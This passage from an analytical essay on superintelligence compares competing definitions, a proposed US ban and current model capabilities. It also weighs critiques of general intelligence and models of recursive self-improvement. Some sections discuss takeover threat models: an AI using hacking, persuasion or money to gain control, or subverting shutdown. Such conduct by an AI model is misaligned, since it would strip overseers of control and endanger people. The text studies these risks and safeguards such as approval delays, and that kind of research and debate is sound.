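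The 2010 cutoff limits which tools people may use. According to Genewein and colleagues, a group restricted to 2010 technology couldn't first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem. Fixing the technology also keeps the human standard from rising whenever people get better software.

Nobody can run this comparison as an experiment, because each task would require tens of thousands of people without access to anything invented since 2010. Some tasks have a rough historical substitute, such as a mathematical conjecture that an entire field failed to prove, but mathematicians have never organised by the thousand to work on one conjecture for ten years. The standard gives a good idea of the intended scale, but a regulator could not apply it directly.

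The report also considers a "human obsolescence" definition, under which a system is an ASI if it performs almost as well alone as with the help of a large group of people. A strong chess engine may already meet this condition within chess, since even a grandmaster can improve few of its moves. Genewein and colleagues reject the definition for two reasons. It might set a much higher bar than their own, because people could use AI to increase their abilities and so remain useful partners to very powerful systems. It also makes it easy to overlook that someone would still have to direct such a system towards results people find worthwhile.

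A system that matches experts in every field but surpasses them in none falls between the report's definitions of AGI and ASI. Genewein and colleagues say it would "arguably" be a form of superintelligence, but most of the older definitions exclude it.

### Petitions, bills and contracts

Hinton and Bengio signed the "Statement on Superintelligence", an October 2025 petition from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. "All humans" could mean each person separately or everyone together, but a petition can leave this open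 because misreading it carries no criminal penalty.

Sanders and Casar's summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act gives two alternative definitions of superintelligence. The first covers systems whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

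The bill's summary uses the phrase "match or exceed", but its press release uses "exceeds". Under the summary's wording, the ban would treat as superintelligence any system that met Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, or DeepMind's, which requires only the ability of a median person on most cognitive tasks. Under the press release's wording, a system that only equalled people would remain legal unless it met the second test.

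The phrase "a broad range" may matter even more, because it could mean far fewer domains than the "virtually all" that Bostrom requires. Under his definition, a few serious weaknesses can disqualify a system, but under this one a model might qualify while still being poor at many ordinary tasks. The summary also does not specify whether human performance means that of a typical adult, an expert or the best person in the world.

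The second test comes closer to what worries people about superintelligence. It does not require general ability, so a system that was exceptional at hacking and ordinary at everything else might qualify. But it is hard to check safely whether a system meets it, and "undermining" a government could require much less than disempowering humanity.

Sanders and Casar propose prison sentences of up to 20 years for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for organisations. With penalties this severe, developers would need to know fairly precisely what is prohibited, and American courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague. The bill would supplement its definition with a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and review procedures. The agency would also monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands.

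Private contracts have already shown how a threshold can affect behaviour. Fletcher and Vu Khan describe leaked terms under which OpenAI could not declare that it had reached AGI until its technology generated $100 billion in profit. That declaration would limit Microsoft's rights to benefit from OpenAI's work. They argue that such a clause may reward delay and ambiguity about what a system can do. Hendrycks and colleagues object to the financial criterion because the iPhone has earned billions without being generally intelligent. Elon Musk has claimed in his lawsuit against OpenAI that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. A criminal ban would give developers a much stronger reason to argue that their own models fall below the threshold.

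President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a name for AI in general. Used this way, the term sets no threshold and includes even chess programs.

### Where current systems fall

Hendrycks and colleagues have published scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, so their figures do not measure what frontier models can do in late 2026. Genewein and colleagues list more recent results, some of which took a lot of computing power. In mathematics, these include a proof about the equations of fluid flow and hundreds of manuscripts from a single batch, many of them written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. AI systems have also translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. They have found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user gain greater control of a computer. Some other results on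 the list are less settled, such as "candidate refutations" of a well-known conjecture in computer science.

The same report lists continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning as clear weaknesses of current models. Continual learning means acquiring new knowledge or skills from experience and keeping them. GPT-5 scored zero on a similar ability. Developers can partly compensate by giving a model a very large input or a searchable store of notes. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions" and doubt they would be enough for work that depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

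The successes also involve tasks whose results can be checked. A proof checker can confirm a proof, and tests can show whether a translated program still works. Fletcher and Vu Khan warn that benchmarks mostly measure performance on well-specified tasks of this kind, whereas people often have to act with conflicting goals and incomplete information. A system can be superhuman at well-specified tasks and still be unreliable under those conditions.

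The table applies each standard to a chess engine, a late-2026 frontier model and a large, coordinated collective of such models. Many of the entries are judgements, because nobody has run the necessary tests.

| Standard | Chess engine | Frontier model | Large collective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg-Hutter measure | Very low score | Score unknown | Score unknown |
| Level 5 general AI, Morris and colleagues | No, only narrow | No | Probably not |
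| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | No | No | Not shown |
| "Human obsolescence" | No, only within chess | No | Probably not |
| Future of Life Institute | No | No | Probably not |
| Bill summary, "match or exceed" | No | Arguably yes | Arguably yes |
| Press release, "exceeds" | No | Depends on the people and tasks chosen | Arguably yes |
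| Bill's disempowerment test | No | Not shown | Not shown |
| President Trump's usage | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The definitions disagree most about the frontier model. It can at least match a typical adult in mathematics, programming, translation, factual knowledge and many kinds of writing, which is a broad range by any ordinary reading. A prosecutor could therefore argue that it meets the first definition in the bill's summary. But it fails DeepMind's standard because it doesn't reliably outperform even individual experts at virtually all tasks, let alone tens of thousands of them. The bill could therefore outlaw the model as a superintelligence even though it probably isn't an AGI under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.

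It is harder to judge whether a collective of AIs counts as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues allow a single ASI to consist of millions of instances, which could share what they learn much faster than people can. Running more copies does not make any one of them more intelligent, but an organised group of copies might achieve far more than they could separately. If a task divides into many parts with checkable answers, such as searching a large program for security flaws, a collective might already do better than a large group of experts with 2010 technology. But on a task that needs sound planning over several years, a million copies could all make the same mistake.

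## Whether intelligence is one scale, and whether more of it brings power

The definitions, tests and bills described so far all rank systems by ability. Some critics reject the ranking because they think intelligence has too many separate dimensions for one mind to count as smarter than another. Others think no mind, human or artificial, is general. Still others accept that machines may become far more intelligent than people but doubt that this would give them much power.

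### Many kinds of intelligence

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, a 2017 essay on his website The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argues that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He objects to graphs, such as one in Bostrom's 2014 book, that rank minds along a line from small animals to geniuses, as if intelligence were one quantity like loudness. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no person can do. Nobody has found a single measure that correctly ranks the intelligence of a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla. Kelly expects artificial minds to be just as varied. He points out that industrial machines as a class can outrun and outlift any human, but no single machine beats an average person at everything that person does.

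The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), called it a fallacy to treat success at a narrow task as a first step along a continuous path to general intelligence. On her view, a better chess program may not be any closer to understanding a conversation.

Even if intelligence has several dimensions, some minds can still be ranked. Suppose three minds have scores for reasoning, memory and persuasion of (9, 9, 8), (5, 6, 4) and (4, 9, 2). The first mind beats the second on all three, so it ranks higher however much weight each ability gets. The order of the second and third depends on the weights, because the second reasons and persuades better but the third remembers more. Bostrom's 2014 definition and Yudkowsky's ladder compare abilities domain by domain, and a system far ahead of people in virtually all domains would be like the first mind. Kelly's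 objection is much stronger against claims about whether today's unevenly skilled models are smarter than people.

The argument about losing control assumes even less, only that AI would be better than humans at the tasks that would decide a conflict. Kelly's own comparison with industrial machines illustrates this. A tank cannot button a shirt, but an army with tanks will usually defeat one without them.

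Kelly also claims that every engineering design involves trade-offs and that a "do everything" mind will lose to specialised ones. This may be true of any single network. But a general system can use specialists as tools, as a person uses a calculator, and a language model that can run a chess engine plays as well as the engine. Kelly expects people to combine different artificial minds into larger "societies", though he thinks even these will do some things worse than humans. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI takeover above zero and supports work on giving AI systems human values.

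### The common factor in benchmark scores

Dimensions of intelligence that are separate in principle may still be correlated. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain it. AI models show a similar pattern. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared how models rank on different benchmarks. The median rank correlation between two benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68).

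Some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released far apart in time will rank in much the same order on almost any benchmark. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better. A fairer test would compare models released around the same time, but there are fewer of those and their scores are closer together.

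*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a way to put AI models and benchmarks on a single scale. The method estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, then predicts the model's score on the benchmark from the two. Epoch AI uses this method in its Capabilities Index, which combines 39 benchmarks and predicts most individual scores well.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for differences between models that a single capability score misses. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. The first such sum accounts for about half of the variation and gives every listed benchmark a positive weight, so a model that does well on one tends to do well on the rest. The second accounts for much less and is only borderline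 significant. Models that score high on it are good at operating computers and carrying out multi-step tasks, but comparatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The analysis filled gaps in the data with scores from the most similar models, which may have made the common factor look stronger than it is.

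Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common factor. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and raising it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's heavy investment in programming did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. Other studies differ on how many abilities there are. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one from 2023 that found three factors in language models (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and another from that year that found only one.

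This matters for control. If the deep explanation is right, training a model to do mathematics could also make it better at hacking and strategy, even if nobody wanted that. If the contingent explanation is right, developers could in principle leave out some dangerous skills, although programming and long-range planning are among the skills customers most want.

The common factor is also less useful for comparing models with people. For years, most people could easily solve certain visual puzzles that the best models could not, while the same models did far better than most people on graduate-level science questions. A single number can't represent both results. The distances between scores are also doubtful. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores six out of ten on a test is not 50 per cent better at mathematics than someone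 who scores four, and that the intervals on Epoch AI's index, like those between IQ scores, depend on modelling assumptions. The index can therefore support the claim that one model is more capable than another, but it can't show that a model "greatly" exceeds people, which Bostrom's definition requires.

### Whether human intelligence is general

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast in December 2025 that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that he thinks people seem general to themselves only because they can't see what they are unable to do. He said people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through large numbers of possible moves, and machines that can search are much better.

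LeCun also co-wrote a longer version of the argument. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) describes Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best human chess player ever, as good at chess only by human standards. Evolution shaped people for survival in the physical world, so walking feels easy and chess feels hard, although chess has turned out to be much easier for computers.

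Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would work equally well on every possible problem. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain and the networks behind current AI are approximately Turing machines, idealised computers that can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. With enough data as well, they could in principle learn anything computable.

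Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have finite time, memory and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. A simple count supports them. There are 2ⁿ combinations of n binary inputs, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) different rules that give a yes-or-no answer for every combination. With 60 inputs, that is 2 raised to a power of about 10¹⁸. A system with 10¹⁵ bits of memory has only 2^(10¹⁵) possible states, so it can represent only a vanishingly small share of the rules. Hassabis's criterion is also very easy to meet, since a home computer from the 1980s would pass it if it had unlimited time and memory.

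His better point was that it is amazing people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. This is evidence that human abilities transfer to new problems, even with limited time and memory. It doesn't show that people can learn everything, but the kind of generality that matters for superintelligence doesn't require that.

The chess example also undermines Kelly's suggestion that the limit of intelligence could be at the human level or only slightly above it. If a cheap computer can play far better than the best human, human ability is not the limit in chess, and there is little reason to assume it is the limit in fields where people have no machine to compare themselves with.

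François Chollet, a French AI researcher, objects to equating intelligence with skill, because developers can give a system skill at a particular task by using enough training data. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its built-in knowledge and experience. If one program reaches master level at a new game after a hundred practice games and another needs a hundred million, they play equally well at the end, but the first is far more intelligent by Chollet's definition.

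A model could therefore outperform people in virtually all domains, and so meet Bostrom's definition, without being very intelligent in Chollet's sense. It would be no less dangerous to people who opposed it with familiar methods, because the danger would come from its skill, however it had acquired that skill. But if they tried something new, a model that learned slowly might fail badly, and they would have a better chance of regaining control.

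Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for what they call superhuman adaptable intelligence instead of generality. They define it as intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also fill gaps in human abilities. Pursuing this goal could still produce superintelligence, because a single system that had learned all those tasks would meet Bostrom's definition. Several specialised systems would be a different case, but someone could connect them.

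### What the no-free-lunch theorems average over

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. These theorems state that all learning algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems of a given type. If no algorithm is best overall, general intelligence can look impossible.

A small example shows why the theorems hold. Suppose there are four objects, each with a hidden label of "yes" or "no", so there are 16 possible ways to label them. A learner sees the labels of three objects and has to guess the fourth. Whatever the three labels are, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit them, one with "yes" for the fourth object and one with "no". If all 16 are equally likely, every learner is right half the time. Even after seeing three yeses, a learner does no better by guessing "yes" than by guessing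 "no".

The result depends on giving every labelling the same weight. Suppose instead that simple patterns are more likely, so that "all yes" and "all no" each have a probability of 1/4, and the other 14 labellings share the remaining half equally, at 1/28 each. After three yeses, the odds that the fourth is also "yes" are 1/4 to 1/28, or seven to one. A learner who expects patterns to continue is right about 71 per cent of the time overall, even without knowing in advance which simple pattern it will meet, while one who expects them to break is right only about 29 per cent of the time.

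*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) objects to equal weights because they make random data as likely as structured data, which it considers absurd for any real situation. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) instead favours problems with short descriptions, an idea Legg and Hutter also used in their measure, and proves that some algorithms then do better than others. These weights favour structure of any kind, whatever the field. But the ideal algorithms in the proof can only be approximated, not fully computed, so the result doesn't supply a practical general learner.

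Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems mostly produce data with short descriptions and that neural networks are biased towards such data. They found that networks designed for images could also compress data from apparently unrelated fields. A shared bias towards simplicity would help explain why developers have been able to replace many specialised programs with a few kinds of general model.

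Goldfeder and colleagues also make the more practical argument that a system spreading a fixed amount of energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none left for each, so a specialist will beat it. This rules out excellence at every possible task. But the number of tasks that matter to people, or that would matter in a struggle for control, is finite. Many of these tasks rely on arithmetic, language and causal reasoning, so energy spent on one can help with another.

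### Gorillas, superpowers and normal technology

None of this shows that a superintelligence would be powerful. In his 2014 book, Bostrom compares people with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger, but their survival now depends more on human decisions than on what they do. He thinks human survival could depend on a superintelligence in the same way. He also lists six "cognitive superpowers" that could let a superintelligence turn its intelligence into control, in effect a first attempt to name the abilities that would decide a conflict. They are improving its own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research, and economic productivity.

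The gorilla comparison leaves out how long people took to become powerful. An unarmed person is no match for a gorilla, and people had modern brains long before they had rifles or chainsaws. Their power came from knowledge and tools that accumulated over many generations. An AI system wouldn't have to rediscover all that knowledge, since developers train it on much of what people have written, but it would still need access to the tools.

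Unlike gorillas, people can also choose which AI systems to build, inspect them, and use some to guard against others. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a study of AI interviews on Lex Fridman's podcast, describes LeCun's version of this argument. He expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant at least as intelligent as any system that tries to manipulate them, and thinks the assistant will block such attempts like a spam filter. He also expects breakthroughs to spread so fast that nobody will keep a decisive lead. His argument assumes that the defending systems will be reliable and about as capable as the attackers, and whether they will be is part of the debate about control.

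Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, made the fullest case against equating intelligence with power in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They define power as the ability to change one's environment, and argue that human power comes from technology rather than biological intelligence, which has hardly changed in thousands of years. On this view, AI is one more technology that can increase human power. "Normal" technologies, such as electricity and the internet, can still be very important. As Genewein and colleagues summarise the forecast, AI's effects will be no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and will come at a pace that lets societies adapt.

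Much of their case concerns the delay between invention and use. A laboratory may produce a new method in months, but hospitals, banks and power companies then have to test products, retrain staff and satisfy regulators. This slows the spread of AI most where mistakes would be most dangerous, and gives people time to keep control by ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on access. The weak point is that an AI system might not need an organisation to adopt it. It might, for example, get access to a company's computers by hacking them.

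In a joint article in late 2025 with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters who expect much faster progress, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that a strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a few years. They still thought that was unlikely to happen. So they disagree with Bostrom mainly about whether an extremely capable system will exist soon and how quickly anyone would give it important work, and less about what it could do.

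### Luuk's model of discovery

Kelly's essay contains another objection to the idea that intelligence brings power. He uses "thinkism" for the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that nobody can cure ageing just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because experiments on living cells take time, and that even physicists a thousand times more intelligent would learn nothing new about some particles without a collider. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) turns a similar argument into a mathematical model.

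Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, treats discovery as a search through a list of hypotheses. A share r of them are productive and the rest are a waste of time. At each step, an agent with selection skill b picks the best productive hypothesis with probability b, and otherwise picks one at random. Its chance of choosing a productive hypothesis is therefore

b + (1 − b)r

The table compares a superintelligent agent with a skill of 0.9 and an ordinary agent with a skill of 0.1.

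| Productive share r | Superintelligent agent | Ordinary agent | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 0.01 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 90% | 10% | 9 |

If most hypotheses are productive, even a poor chooser does well, so extra skill adds little. If hardly any are productive, random choice almost never helps, and the more skilled chooser's advantage approaches the ratio of the two skills, but it can't exceed a factor of nine however hard the problem is.

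Luuk then simulated the search in six scenarios, running each 100 times. The agents started with either 70 or 10 per cent of the relevant knowledge, and could test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test took one unit of time in the four digital scenarios and 100 units in the two physical ones. Some scenarios added ten approval gates, which made certain important steps take 20 times as long as a normal test in the digital scenarios and five times as long in the physical ones.

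| Scenario | Starting knowledge | Useless hypotheses added per real one | Ordinary agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the dots | 70% | 0 | 22 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Disaster waiting to happen | 70% | 3 | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 9 | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with gates | 10% | 9 | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 9 | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
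| Physical with gates | 10% | 9 | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Luuk sees a dilemma here for anyone who predicts a very fast takeover. In the first scenario, the superintelligent agent has little to speed up. In the second, its advantage is four times as large, but mainly because the ordinary agent is slower. In the physical scenario, it keeps its ninefold advantage but still needs over 90 times as long as in the digital one, because it has to wait for each test. The gates slow it disproportionately, since it wastes so little time elsewhere. But in the digital domain, the superintelligent agent with gates still finishes well before the ordinary agent without them.

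The ceiling of nine comes entirely from the choice of 0.9 and 0.1. Luuk also tested weaker agents with skills of 0.009 and 0.0009, which raise the ceiling to 100 and 1,000. The largest advantage in the simulations was about 82. Nobody has measured b for human scientists, and it probably falls as problems get harder. The ceiling may therefore rise with difficulty in practice, even though it looks independent of difficulty in the formula.

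Luuk also assumes that intelligence affects which test an agent chooses but not how long the test takes. He calls this the model's strongest structural commitment. A more intelligent agent might design an experiment that tests many hypotheses at once, find a faster substitute, or develop a theory that makes some experiments unnecessary. Luuk replies that a new method is itself a hypothesis that someone has to test at the old speed. This is true of the first test, but once the method is confirmed, it can shorten the tests that follow. Suppose a project needs 100 successive tests of 100 days each, or 10,000 days in all. If the first test confirms a method that cuts each later one to ten days, the project takes 1,090 days. Luuk accepts that better instruments could have this effect and that his simulation doesn't capture it.

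DeepMind's AlphaFold can predict in minutes many protein structures that once took months of laboratory work to determine, but it learned to do so from structures that researchers had already measured. Some experiments would be hard to speed up this way. A trial of whether a drug prevents disease over ten years takes about ten years, unless researchers find an early sign that reliably predicts the result.

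He makes an exception for purely digital work, such as finding software flaws, breaking into networks or manipulating financial systems, where a test may take seconds and an agent can run many at once. He agrees that a system could gain ability and control quickly there, and recommends requiring delays and physical approvals for critical actions, which he calls putting "physics in the loop". The exception is large because AI systems are already good at programming and finding security flaws, and many physical systems, including power grids and laboratories, depend on computers.

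Luuk's wider account of power has a similar limitation. He scores intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1 and writes an agent's real-world impact as IKC + KC + C. An agent with no control therefore has no impact, however intelligent it is, while a dictator of ordinary ability can do enormous harm. With full knowledge and control, raising intelligence from 0 to 1 lifts the total only from 2 to 3. But this follows from how he built the formula, which he describes as an accounting device, not a measured law. The formula also gives impact at a single moment, whereas Bostrom claims that an intelligent system would use persuasion, hacking and money to raise C over time. Luuk separately argues that independent approvals can slow this step, which depends on how well institutions design and enforce them.

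### Objections to the definition and to the conclusion

The objections about dimensions and generality mostly concern the definition. Kelly and Epoch AI's data give good reasons to distrust a single score that covers both people and machines, and especially the word "greatly". LeCun's argument and the no-free-lunch theorems rule out a mind that is excellent at every conceivable problem. A definition can meet these objections by specifying the tasks, the people a system must outperform, and by how much. Kelly's claim about trade-offs is the main exception, because if it held even for combinations of systems, nothing could be superhuman at enough of the important tasks.

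Slow experiments, slow adoption and restricted access would make a sudden loss of control less likely, even if a system met every definition of superintelligence. These limits offer the least protection against a system that gains power digitally or that people have already put in charge of important work. Koçak and colleagues found that the podcast's optimists and pessimists about existential risk differed mainly over causes and forecasts, and much less over definitions. The study covers only that podcast's guests, and it used language models to extract their arguments. But if the pattern holds more widely, agreeing on what "superintelligence" means would not settle most of the dispute about its dangers.

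## The argument that self-improvement would produce superintelligence quickly

The claim that superintelligence could arrive too fast for institutions to adapt rests mostly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that makes AI, so that each gain helps to produce the next. If this feedback loop were strong enough, it would cause an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence. Whether it is strong enough depends on whether AI systems get better at finding improvements faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

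### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one than people can. Since people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, it could design one better than itself. That machine could do the same, and so on. Good, as Chalmers quotes him, thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. But the argument shows only that each machine could be better than the last. The improvements might get smaller at each step, or take longer and longer.

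Chalmers's version states the missing assumption. He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

The step from AI to AI+ relies on an "extendible" method of making intelligent systems, meaning one that people can easily improve. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible. Neither is brain emulation, because beyond a certain point a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Programs and learning algorithms are more promising, since programmers can nearly always improve them.

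Chalmers argues for the step from AI+ to AI++ by imagining a chain of systems, each created by the one before. The first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator by some ratio, such as 10 per cent. If every system can build a successor that is more intelligent by at least the same ratio, the chain will eventually reach any level of intelligence. The argument requires what he calls the proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence always brings a matching gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

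The outcome depends heavily on the thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence passes a hundred times its starting level at the 49th improvement. If the gains instead start at 10 per cent and halve with each generation, the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. His argument requires the thesis to hold only for enough generations to reach superintelligence. He also restates the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. This version requires only that some ability, such as programming, helps systems create successors with more of the same ability, and that other important abilities rise with it.

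His main evidence for proportionality is a comparison between Turing and an average person. He says the difference in their design abilities was relatively small, but Turing helped to produce the computer and the average person produced nothing of comparable importance. Thorstad replies in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing machines. This criticism succeeds against the example and leaves the proportionality thesis without much support, but it doesn't show that the thesis is false.

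Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described in 1985. Suppose AI systems design computer chips, and each doubling of chip speed takes two years of work as the designers experience it. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Chalmers acknowledges that physical limits would stop the process before then. The calculation also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work.

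### Bostrom's equation

In his 2014 book, Bostrom put effort and difficulty into one equation:

Rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that people and machines put into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much of this effort it takes to produce one more unit of intelligence. People supply nearly all the effort at first, but the system may later supply most of it, and the effort then grows as the system improves.

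The result depends on what happens to recalcitrance. In the table, the system supplies all the effort, in proportion to its intelligence I, which starts at 1. The unit of time is arbitrary.

| Recalcitrance | Rate of improvement | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Type of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in step with intelligence (I) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Linear |
| Stays constant (1) | I | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | Exponential |
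| Falls in inverse proportion (1/I) | I² | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | Hyperbolic, infinite at time 1 |

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall (2017) uses the linear case to argue that self-improvement alone does not guarantee an intelligence explosion. If a system finds the easy improvements first and each new one is harder to find, its ability may only grow fast enough to keep up with the difficulty.

In Bostrom's most dramatic example, a system's intelligence grows hyperbolically. As Thorstad reports it, the system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures follow if outside researchers initially contribute as much to improving the system as the system itself does, and keep their effort constant. No real system could become infinitely intelligent, so the example at most describes growth before some limit stops it.

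To justify the assumption that recalcitrance falls, Bostrom supposes that a system's capacity has doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's law and software progress. (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.) If effort is constant and each doubling takes the same time, improvement must be getting easier in proportion to the level already reached. But Thorstad points out that effort rose greatly, since economists estimate that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. He also denies that doubling the number of transistors doubled intelligence.

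Bostrom has other reasons to expect low recalcitrance around the human level. A system might improve suddenly if it read a huge library or moved to much more hardware, or if its developers found one missing insight. In a comment on *Superintelligence 6*, the reading-group notes on this chapter, one reader doubted the library and hardware routes because developers would probably have used available text and cheap hardware already, just to get a system to the human level. Current practice supports this objection, since developers train models on enormous amounts of text and billions of dollars' worth of chips long before the models match people at everything. Another commenter replied that a human-level system might earn or steal resources that weaker systems couldn't get.

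The same notes summarise Bostrom's three speeds for the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. According to Thorstad, Bostrom considered a moderate or fast takeoff highly likely.

Benthall also tries to show that one important ability, prediction, is hard for a system to improve by itself. He models the system as using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each hypothesis as data arrive. Such a system can improve its calculations only until they are exact and as fast as its hardware allows. It can't choose better starting beliefs without evidence, and it has to get new data from the outside world. This is correct, but it gives little indication of how much room for improvement remains. A system could be very far from these limits when it reached human level, and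 it might buy hardware and collect data as companies do. Benthall says his argument is not decisive.

### A growth model of AI research

A later model, adapted from the economics of innovation, separates the effects that Bostrom combines in recalcitrance:

dA/dt = A^(1−b) × L^a

- **A** is the level of AI software, measured by how much useful work it can do on a fixed stock of chips.
- **dA/dt** is the rate at which A improves.
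- **L** is the amount of research effort.
- **a** measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. If a is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate, perhaps because they duplicate each other's work.
- **b** measures how quickly improvements get harder to find as A rises.

If AI systems do all the research, doubling the software's efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The equation then becomes dA/dt = A^(1+a−b), and each doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before. Growth accelerates if a is greater than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if a is smaller.

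The next table sets b at 1 and assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

| | a = 1.2 | a = 1 | a = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1 | 1.23 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 1 year | 6.5 years |
| Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain | 5.8 years | 10 years | 30 years |

Acceleration alone is therefore not enough for a sudden takeoff. With a = 1.2, growth becomes infinite in theory, but only after 7.7 years. The length of the first doubling matters just as much. If full automation cut it to one month, ten doublings would take about six months with a = 1.2 and two and a half years with a = 0.7. Even with a = 0.7, where growth slows down, the change could be too quick for most legislatures to respond.

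Published estimates do not settle which of these columns applies. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), an analysis for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio of a to b, with a median of 1.2. On a logarithmic scale, about 40 per cent of that range lies below 1, where growth slows. The range is wide because researchers have few good measurements of past software progress or the effort behind it, and nobody has observed a field in which machines do all the research. Yudkowsky had earlier identified the returns on "cognitive reinvestment" as the main issue and called the economics of an intelligence explosion an open problem.

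### Harder ideas and flatter curves

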